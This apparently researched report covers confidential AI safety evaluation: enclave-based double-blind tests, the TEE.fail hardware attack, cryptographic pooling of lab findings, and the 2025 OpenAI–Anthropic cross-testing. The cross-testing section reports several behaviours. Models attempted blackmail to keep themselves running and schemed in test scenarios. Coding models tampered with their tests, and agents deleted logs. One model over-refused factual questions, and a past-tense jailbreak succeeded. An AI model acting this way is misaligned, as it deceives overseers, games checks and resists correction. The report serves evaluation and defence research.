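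The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, went first. Its questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains, and were part of a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them.

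Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with private questions it had designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, with a single H100 and an Intel processor that encrypted the main memory. Even these details reveal something about the model's size, which developers often keep secret. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that the model's weights take up less than that.

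The technical report gives no scores, number of questions or running times. It puts the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilots. The pilots are therefore good evidence that a large developer will put a proprietary model into an enclave with questions the developer can't see, but not of how safe the model is or whether earlier tests had overstated its safety. Google and AVERI could have learned something about the latter by comparing the model's scores on the reserve questions and on similar public AILuminate questions. If the model did much better on the public ones, it had probably seen them before.

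Trask and colleagues also report three ways in which the set-up fell short of the design:

- **Uninspected code:** The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and the allowlist did not cover all of it. Rewriting the model to use only public software would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders can't repeat:** Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the fingerprints to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file.
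- **Google's role in attestation:** Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

### When one company has several roles

In the Gemini pilots, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped check the enclave. The 2024 pilot divided these roles among more companies.

| Role | 2024 pilot | Gemini pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic (with GPT-2 as a stand-in) | Google |
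| Source of the questions | UK AISI (with public data as a stand-in) | MLCommons, Singapore's institute |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Makers of the protected chips | AMD, NVIDIA | Intel, NVIDIA |
| Verification of the attestation | Microsoft, NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA software |

Most of the risk from this concentration of roles falls on the evaluators, because Google's weights never leave its own cloud. The evaluators have to trust that an enclave on Google's machines keeps Google out, and they depend partly on Google for the evidence. The argument that a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to collude is also weaker here. If an evaluator accepts Google's word for what the enclave is running, Google could probably deceive it without Intel's help.

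The guarantee's value depends on which threat worries the evaluator. It is strong against accidents. A company can spoil a test without bad faith if its systems routinely record the questions they receive and another team later collects those records as training data. An enclave largely prevents this because the company has no readable copy to collect. It should also stop a curious employee acting alone.

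The guarantee is much weaker against a deliberate decision by Google to break it, and may add little to the protection a contract gives. Google seems unlikely to do this, since it would need the help of several teams and would endanger a security product it sells to other customers. But a rival developer or a foreign government with classified questions might not want to rely on that.

Moving the test to another company's cloud would separate the roles, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop AI models, so a neutral host would have to be a smaller cloud company or perhaps a government. The evaluators would also gain a lot if Google stayed the host but let them verify the chipmakers' signatures themselves and inspect the rest of the code.

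The security firm Trail of Bits examined a similar arrangement at Meta, which uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The enclaves are supposed to keep Meta out even though Meta runs the machines. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems its auditors found before the launch, including eight high-severity ones.

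In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the measurements. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add harmful code while the attestation still looked valid. In another, the attestation contained no random number from the user, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have reused its old report indefinitely. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

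Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect data in this way and that the faults came from how Meta built the system. But Meta's engineers missed these faults, and a user who checked the attestation would have missed them too. An evaluator with valuable questions would therefore be wise to ask for an independent audit of the whole system before relying on an attestation.

### TEE.fail and the limits of the hardware

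In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware itself. The name comes from "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. An attacker needs physical access to the computer and a device that reads the traffic between its processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand parts.

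With this equipment, the researchers extracted signing keys from an Intel processor with all the latest security updates. They could then forge attestations that made an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. They also ran AI software outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's check, and extracted secret keys from an enclave on an AMD processor. The attack affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies that protected the main memory in the Gemini and 2024 pilots.

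Neither chipmaker promises that its products will prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel leaves its earlier position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the weakness in existing chips.

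The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents space in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers. It is less reassuring for an evaluator who uses an enclave to avoid relying on the operator. In the Gemini pilots, the company that controlled access to the building also owned the model being tested.

Some services now check that an enclave's hardware is in a known data centre before they trust it. This protects users from a stranger with a doctored machine, but not from the data centre's owner. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, discusses enclosures that prevent physical tampering or at least record it. An evaluator could inspect such an enclosure before and after a test. This would restore some of the human supervision that enclaves are supposed to replace, but inspecting one enclosure is easier than supervising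 everyone who might read the questions.

### Larger models and deeper tests

The strongest models are far too large for a single H100, so an evaluator would have to check that each of many GPUs is protected and that the links between them are encrypted. Participants in FAR.AI's May 2026 workshop heard that enclaves were not yet practical for models whose weights fill several terabytes.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since tried a model between these extremes. It ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in protected mode. Besides testing the model's answers, it recorded the model's internal activity with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. Researchers can use such recordings to look for things that don't appear in the answers, such as signs of deception.

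*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. Encryption slows traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and the tool makes them exchange many more messages. The authors work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in showing that it works well. Even so, a slowdown of a third is tolerable for a safety test, since a 10-hour test would take a little over 13 hours.

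The Pour Demain work used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it involved no secret weights. But it suggests that enclaves could give evaluators some of the deeper access that developers now grant only to a few trusted organisations. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, because recordings of a model's internal activity reveal much more about it than a list of scores does.

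Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might also help contain a model during a dangerous test. If a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprints would no longer match and the enclave could stop at once. This would require the enclave to keep taking measurements throughout the test, but the method they describe measures each layer as it loads.

### Attestable Audits

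A double-blind evaluation shows the evaluator how a model performed, but a customer or rival developer may also want to know whether the model on sale is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step system, designed at the University of Cambridge, for checking this.

In an optional preparation step, an enclave compresses the model to fit the available hardware and attests that the smaller version came from the original. A second enclave then runs the audit. It publishes an attestation in a public log, linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. Finally, the company serves the model to users from an enclave that loads only weights whose fingerprint matches the log. Each answer comes with an attestation, so a user can check which model produced it and how that model scored.

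The seven steps of the Gemini pilots include no such link to the model that customers use. With such a link, a lab sharing evaluation results could prove to a competitor that a particular model got a particular score on an agreed test, without revealing the model. The competitor would not have to take the result on trust or ask an intermediary to repeat the test.

The Cambridge researchers published the measurements missing from the Gemini report, but they worked with a small public model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU, and they compressed the model to fit. They ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic requests. The table compares the results, with accuracy measured on the general knowledge test. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

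| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU multiplied it by about 22, though the Pour Demain test suggests that newer hardware can avoid most of that increase. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

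Their prototype also concentrates trust in one company, because Amazon both designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several companies' enclaves, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it copies the weights and the questions to more enclaves, and breaking any one of them would be enough to leak both.

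### The American research agreement

The US government is also looking into the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement on 27 March 2026. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. They expect the research to inform voluntary standards and best practice.

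The announcement names no developer and reports no evaluation. Its only example of what CAISI might measure is AI's effect on workers and productivity, which differs considerably from testing for dangerous capabilities. It also mentions national security as a reason for confidentiality, and a government may need enclaves most in that area. The law may bar an agency from sending a company a classified question about nuclear weapons, whatever contract they sign.

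### Pooling findings from several developers

Each of these tests involved one model and one source of questions at a time. Rival developers that want to compare their failures need an enclave that combines secrets from all of them.

Trask and colleagues explain the principle with the "Millionaire's Problem", in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation and then send their numbers. Cryptographic methods can do the same without trusted hardware.

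The three developers whose coding models had tampered with their tests could use an enclave in a similar way. They would agree on a program that reads their logs of training changes and lists any change that came just before the fault at all three. The program would keep no memory of the logs, whereas members of a clean team would remember what they read and could later work for a competitor.

But a program of this kind can answer only the questions it was written to answer. Unlike the clean team, it couldn't request another training run when the logs alone were inconclusive, and it might miss a change that the developers had described in different words. An AI model inside the enclave could read the logs more flexibly, but the developers would have to trust its judgement and make sure it didn't repeat anybody's secrets in its answer. FAR.AI's workshop listed this kind of confidential analysis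 by AI as a question for future research.

An enclave also can't verify that the logs are complete and accurate. Attestation proves only what the program did with its inputs, so a developer that submits an empty or misleading log will get the same answer as the others. Somebody would still have to screen the contributions, perhaps by inspecting a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

No group of frontier developers appears to have pooled safety findings in an enclave. The closest precedent Trask and colleagues mention comes from medicine. MedPerf, an MLCommons platform, tests medical AI models on private data held at different institutions without moving the data, and a later project ran encrypted medical imaging models in Google's enclaves. These projects evaluated models but did not look for the cause of a failure that competitors shared.

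Rivals could take a smaller step with the methods they already have. An evaluator could run the same private questions on each developer's model in turn, using a separate enclave for each so that no developer would have to put its material alongside a rival's. The evaluator would see only the answers, and could publish a comparison or tell each company privately how it did. The questions would stay secret after every test, so companies tested later would have no advantage.

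The clean team found that with only three members, the result itself can expose a developer. Better hardware wouldn't fix this problem for a true pool either, because the result could expose a developer even if the enclave kept every log secret.

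## Cryptographic pooling and the problem of having few contributors

Rivals that use an enclave still have to trust the chipmaker, and TEE.fail showed that somebody with physical access can defeat the hardware. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for trusted hardware. Several parties exchange scrambled numbers under an agreed procedure and compute a joint result without any person or machine holding all the inputs in readable form. Related methods find the entries that two lists have in common, run a program on encrypted data, or prove that a lab ran a stated test. Adding up a few numbers with these methods takes almost no computing power, but running a large AI model is extremely slow.

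### Adding up secret counts

Suppose labs A, B and C have seen 12, 7 and 30 cases of a coding agent deleting its own logs. They want to know the total without revealing their own counts. They agree to work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

Each lab splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count modulo 100. Lab A, whose count is 12, picks 45 and 80, which add up to 125, or 25 modulo 100. Its third share has to be 87, because 25 + 87 = 112, or 12 modulo 100.

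| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Lab B | 60 | 21 | 26 | 7 |
| Lab C | 5 | 90 | 35 | 30 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 10 | 91 | 48 | 49 |

Each lab keeps one share and sends the other two to its rivals. It then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 10, 91 and 48, make 149, so the total is 49. (The labs need a modulus larger than any total they could reach, or a total of 149 cases would also look like 49.)

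No single share reveals a lab's count. Lab B receives only the 80 from lab A, and A's count could still be anything from 0 to 99, since the two shares B hasn't seen could make up any difference. But lab A can subtract its own 12 from the total and learn that B and C had 37 cases between them. If A and B work together, they can subtract their combined 19 and learn that C had 30. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts. With only two labs, each could work out the other's count from the total.

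The whole procedure takes six private messages and three announcements. Boston-area employers have used similar methods to pool payroll figures and measure the pay gap between men and women. For AI labs, the procedure would suit counts of near misses, or hours spent testing for a particular danger.

### Finding what two lists have in common

Two labs may each keep a list of accounts they have banned for seeking help with weapons. If the same person has tried both services, both labs would want to know, but neither wants to hand over its whole list. Private set intersection lets them find the shared entries without revealing the rest.

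The labs could try exchanging a hash of each entry, the kind of fingerprint that enclaves use to check software. But lab B could hash millions of known email addresses and see which ones matched A's list. A common method prevents this by giving each lab a secret number, *a* or *b*. Lab A turns each entry *x* into a large number *h*(*x*), raises it to the power *a* in a form of modular arithmetic that is very hard to reverse, and sends the result to B. Lab B raises that result to the power *b* and returns it. B also sends its own entries raised to the power *b*, and A raises those to the power *a*. If both labs have the same entry, A ends up with the same number twice, because

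(*h*(*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*h*(*x*)<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>.

The work grows in proportion to the length of the lists, and an ordinary computer can compare lists of 100,000 entries within minutes. An evaluator could also use the method to check whether its private test questions appear in a developer's training data.

The method finds only exact matches, so it works well for account names and malicious files but poorly for jailbreaks, where changing one comma would hide a match. It also can't stop a lab from adding guesses to its list to find out what its rival knows.

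### Running a model on hidden data

In principle, the same methods could run a double-blind evaluation without an enclave. The difficulty is multiplication. Each party can add shares by itself, but to multiply two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, the parties have to prepare and then exchange messages. They start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of the product *ab*. They reveal only the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random to everyone. Each party can then calculate its share of the answer from

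*xy* = *ab* + *ea* + *db* + *de*.

A large model does billions of multiplications for every token. Between them, it does other operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, that need several more rounds of messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models on hidden data and finds that these other operations account for most of the overhead.

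Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages by letting a computer work directly on encrypted numbers. The computer can combine an encrypted 12 and an encrypted 7 into an encrypted 19, which only the key holder can read. An intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum could add up its members' encrypted counts this way, if the members split the key so that the Forum could not decrypt any single count. A government could also encrypt a classified question and send it to a developer, whose model would produce an encrypted answer. The developer could not read the question, and the model's weights would stay on the developer's machines.

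In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of an eight-billion-parameter model on a 128-token encrypted input, using a single H100. That is impressive for homomorphic encryption, but the model is tiny by current standards. Cryptographic methods are also slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system that took about 10 minutes to process one encrypted 128-token input with BERT-base, a much smaller model from 2018. The same paper puts multi-party computation at about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model, while secure hardware adds less than 7% to the running time.

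A modest safety test might have 500 questions with 200-token answers. At five minutes per token, a single installation would take 347 days to finish it. Frontier models are far larger. The largest model in the review by Das and colleagues had 13 billion parameters, and they project that a model with about 70 billion would take minutes to hours per token, after a one-time setup that moves terabytes of data.

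Adding labs slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time to run small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, not counting communication delays between the parties.

Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed also assume that every participant will follow the procedure, though some may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. That may be fair for companies bound by a contract. Protecting against a participant that deliberately breaks the procedure takes considerably more resources.

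### Proving that a lab ran a test

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A lab first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its model's weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that this model produced a particular answer to a particular question. A rival could check the proof on its own and, unlike with an enclave's attestation, would not have to trust a chipmaker.

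Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one run of a model with seven billion parameters. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* said real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years. Six months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves the output of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic has released the code (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

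Two independent systems appeared in the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, while *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the computation.

| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16 billion work on each token | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
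| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 570 seconds for one reply | 8 MB | Designed to, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

At FlashProve's speed, a single chip could process 1,000 test questions of about 1,000 tokens each in a little over two and a half hours. Song reports a proving time 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A company couldn't afford this for every customer's request, but it could for a safety test run once before release.

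The proofs' limited coverage is a bigger problem than their price. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, a reply that somebody has cut short also passes as a complete one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a lab could exploit this by stopping an answer before the dangerous part.

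FlashProve and Sable also prove the output of a converted copy of the model, not the original. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from one run to the next, so both systems first convert the model to whole numbers. In one test, Sable's copy and the original agreed on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Its copies of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. That is close enough for many purposes, but a rare dangerous behaviour might appear in one version and not the other. Song objects that such a proof gives no certainty about the model customers use, and his own system checks the original arithmetic. However, its default settings let a provider skip almost half of the computation without being caught.

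Proofs that require less computation can reveal too much. The March 2026 paper on lightweight proofs describes a method that takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the values inside the model. But each proof contains some of the model's weights. Sable's proofs leak information too, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

Researchers have also applied these proofs to training, which could one day let a lab show that a model had gone through an agreed safety procedure. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proofs for a 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but a real training run processes trillions of tokens.

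A zero-knowledge proof protects only the secrets of the party that makes it. The developer still has to read the test questions to run the test, so an evaluator that wants to keep them private also needs an enclave or one of the slower methods.

### Hiding one lab's number with noise

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one contributor. Let *M* be a procedure that adds random noise to a result before publishing it. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of inputs that differ only in what one lab entered. The procedure has differential privacy with parameter *ε* if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

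Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

If *ε* is 1, changing one lab's entry can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about that lab's entry, even if they know all the other entries. This would protect lab C if A and B worked together to infer its entry.

The usual way to protect a total is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is the most that one contributor can change the total, divided by *ε*. If any lab may report between 0 and 50 cases and *ε* is 1, the scale is 50. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 71.

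The true total is only 49. The noise would be larger than that more than a third of the time, and almost one time in five the labs would publish a negative number of cases. People could learn little from the published total about either lab C or the failure.

The method works well for millions of people because the noise depends on how much one contributor can add, while the total grows with the number of contributors. If a million phone users each report whether an app crashed, one person can change the total by only 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is negligible against a total of 40,000. The labs in the example average about 16 cases each. At that rate, more than 40 labs would have to take part for the standard deviation to fall to a tenth of the total, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members.

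The labs could reduce the noise by weakening the guarantee. With *ε* at 10, the standard deviation falls to 7, but one lab's entry could then make a result 22,000 times as likely. Or they could protect each case instead of each lab, which would shrink the noise to the level in the phone example. But A and B could still work out that C had about 30 cases, which C wanted to hide.

A small group may do better to reveal less. The labs could use multi-party computation to learn only whether the total exceeds 40. If it does, Labs A and B could work out that C had at least 22 cases, but not the exact number. This gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and a series of such questions would gradually narrow down C's number.

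### False and incomparable numbers

Like an enclave, a cryptographic method can't verify that the inputs are true. If lab C enters 0 instead of 30, the labs get a total of 19. A and B then think the failure is much rarer than it is, while C can add 30 to get the correct total. C's lie is hard to detect because its input is secret, and C is willing to take part because of that same secrecy.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that C's entry was between 0 and 50, which would stop C from ruining the total with an absurd number. The labs could also commit to their incident logs as they write them, so that an auditor could later check whether anyone had changed an entry. But an incident that C never logged would still be missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish between checking what a party has declared and finding what it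 has left out. For agreements between states, they suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to find omissions, and both would also work for a pool of companies.

The pooled total can also be misleading when every lab reports honestly. Lab A might count every session in which an agent deleted a log, lab B only the cases that an engineer had confirmed, and lab C every deleted file. Their total of 49 would then be meaningless. Even with a common definition, C's 30 cases might come from three million sessions and B's 7 from 10,000, which would make the failure 70 times as common at B. If the labs shared an ordinary spreadsheet, somebody would probably ask why C's figure was so high. Cryptographic pooling hides the individual figures, so the labs would have to agree on definitions beforehand and test them on invented data.

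### Findings that are explanations

Most safety findings aren't numbers. A lab that learns its rivals have seen 37 cases of log deletion still doesn't know what caused them or how to prevent them. Labs can use secret sharing to add up their counts, but not their explanations. An AI model could compare the explanations inside a secure enclave, but running it on encrypted text would take far too long at present speeds.

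Cryptographic pooling may be most useful for finding out whether the labs have something to discuss. Suppose they agree on a list of 50 known training failures and each secretly ticks the ones it has seen. For each failure, the procedure could let only the labs that ticked it learn whether another lab also had. A lab that was the only one to have seen a failure would reveal nothing to its rivals, and labs that shared one could appoint a clean team to compare the details. A dishonest lab could tick everything to learn what the others had seen, so the clean team would first have to ask each lab for evidence that it had seen the failure.

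### Choosing a method

Structured transparency is a framework for deciding how to use information for an agreed purpose without exposing it to other uses. It separates five requirements that people often treat together as "privacy". *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the same five to organise technical protections for outside testing of AI models. The table applies the five requirements to the count of deleted logs.

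| Requirement | Question for the three labs | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can they get a total without seeing one another's counts? | Secret sharing, homomorphic encryption, an enclave |
| Output privacy | What does the total reveal about one lab? | Differential privacy, a yes-or-no answer, more contributors |
| Input verification | Are the counts true, complete and defined alike? | Committed logs, audits, common definitions |
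| Output verification | Did everyone calculate the total correctly? | Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation |
| Flow governance | Who decides what they may calculate and who sees the result? | A contract, a key split among the labs, an intermediary |

The framework helps because a method that meets one requirement very well may not meet another at all. Secret sharing gives the three labs almost perfect input privacy and requires only a few messages, but it doesn't provide output privacy or input verification. A lab sharing its own evaluation results already knows the inputs and wants rivals to believe the output, so a zero-knowledge proof or an attested enclave would be more useful than secret sharing.

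Flow governance depends mostly on people. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying only on technical fixes for problems that are often social, and describes many of the tools it surveys as hypothetical. Even with working tools, somebody has to decide which questions the labs may ask. If labs A, B and C calculate a total for all three one day and a total for just A and B the next, each answer may look harmless, but subtracting the second from the first gives C's count. An intermediary that never sees the inputs can still record the questions and refuse the second one.

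## Direct safety evaluations between two rival developers

Two developers can also test each other's models without an intermediary. Their testers know from daily work how such models go wrong, and neither side has to trust a third party's staff, hardware or cryptography. But each has to let a competitor look for weaknesses in its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the companies wanted to find blind spots in their own testing.

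### The 2025 exercise

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in late August. OpenAI accessed Anthropic's Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

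OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It left out o3-pro, which according to VentureBeat did not work with the interface Anthropic's tools supported best. GPT-5 came out after the tests. Both companies have since replaced all the models they tested.

OpenAI's tests measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, resists jailbreaks, avoids making up facts, and avoids scheming, which includes lying about its work. OpenAI had designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research, so even this direct exchange relied partly on an outsider.

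Anthropic focused on how models behave in strange or high-stakes situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, AI agents built on Claude generated thousands of long simulated interactions with the models. Staff also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to do harm, such as leaking documents or blackmailing someone. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns in each.

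| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Declining factual questions | OpenAI | Claude models declined as many as 70% |
| Hallucination (making up facts) | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions than Claude and made more errors |
| Refusing requests inappropriately | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | Some in every model; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed delusions |
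| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; almost no difference between the companies |

The 70% and the 4% measure different things. OpenAI tested the models on questions about people and other facts without web search, and preferred that they admit ignorance rather than guess. In one test, Sonnet 4 declined about a third of the history questions and 81% of the music questions. o3 declined far fewer, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but its ratio of right to wrong was about the same as Claude's. Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100, another answers 20, and each gets half of its answers right. The first gives 40 wrong answers and the second gives 10, but they are equally reliable when they answer. Which is safer depends on whether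 a wrong answer harms the user more than no answer.

The misuse results were more serious. In simulations, the three weaker models gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Sycophancy took longer to appear, and a model might push back against a simulated user's paranoid beliefs at first but agree with them later in the conversation. Every model would also attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive.

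OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming scenarios 100 times and averaged the scheming rates, but it saw that a few scenarios could dominate the average. For example, a hypothetical model that schemed in 65 runs of one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 5%, the same as a model that schemed in five runs of every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios had scheming rates below certain thresholds.

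### What each company learned

Anthropic's tests mostly showed OpenAI that it had been studying the right problems. They exposed weaknesses related to misuse and sycophancy, which OpenAI was already working on, and confirmed its own finding that o3 was fairly robust. OpenAI also found the tests on less familiar subjects useful, such as spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. Anthropic argued more generally for developers to compare findings, writing that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests.

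Anthropic got some specific problems to investigate in return. Its models were most vulnerable to a simple jailbreak that puts a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something, which o3 resisted better. In another test, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and decided not to reveal it, but then printed the password while explaining that decision. Reasoning before answering usually helped, but it made Opus 4 scheme more.

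The exercise also exposed a fault in one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit, disguised each in about 20 ways, and had an automatic grader score the answers. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 also refused but listed lawful ways to choose tenants, and the grader marked its answer as a failure.

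The grader made such mistakes with every model, though more often with Claude models. A lab that tests only its own models may never notice that its grader misreads another style of refusal. This seems to be the best evidence that testing a rival's models can improve a lab's own tests, regardless of what the results show about the rival.

OpenAI reported nothing from the exercise as striking as CAISI's hijacking of ChatGPT Agent, which exploited a flaw that OpenAI's engineers had at first dismissed. This is only one comparison, and CAISI tested a different kind of product.

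### What the design could not show

All the models were already on the market, so any warning came too late to affect their release. An ordinary customer could also have run many of the same tests. The rival's cooperation mattered mainly because it allowed testing with relaxed safeguards.

Because each company used its own tests, the scores don't support a ranking of the two. OpenAI had developed many of its prompts and scenarios by attacking its own models, so they could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of its material, which might have introduced bias. Anthropic's text-based tools also didn't follow OpenAI's recommended way of using the API, and this may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Both companies acknowledged such problems. OpenAI suggested that standard testing software would make another round easier, and thought government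 institutes could be especially useful here.

Neither company saw how the other had trained its models. Anthropic could tell that GPT-4.1 helped with dangerous requests, but not whether the training data, the rewards or something else caused this. The three developers in the clean-team example could find the cause of their models' tampering only because they deposited logs of training changes, which a test through an API does not provide.

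The exercise is also weak evidence about whether rivals would privately share confidential information, such as news of a failed training run, because both companies intended to publish. It shows that two rivals will accept public criticism of products they already sell.

### A rival is also a customer

A competitor with an API account can study a model for any purpose, and developers try to limit this through their terms of service. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", to train competing models without its approval, or to reverse engineer its services.

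In the summer of 2025, before the two companies published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking these terms. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to requests about topics such as self-harm and defamation. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice and helped improve safety.

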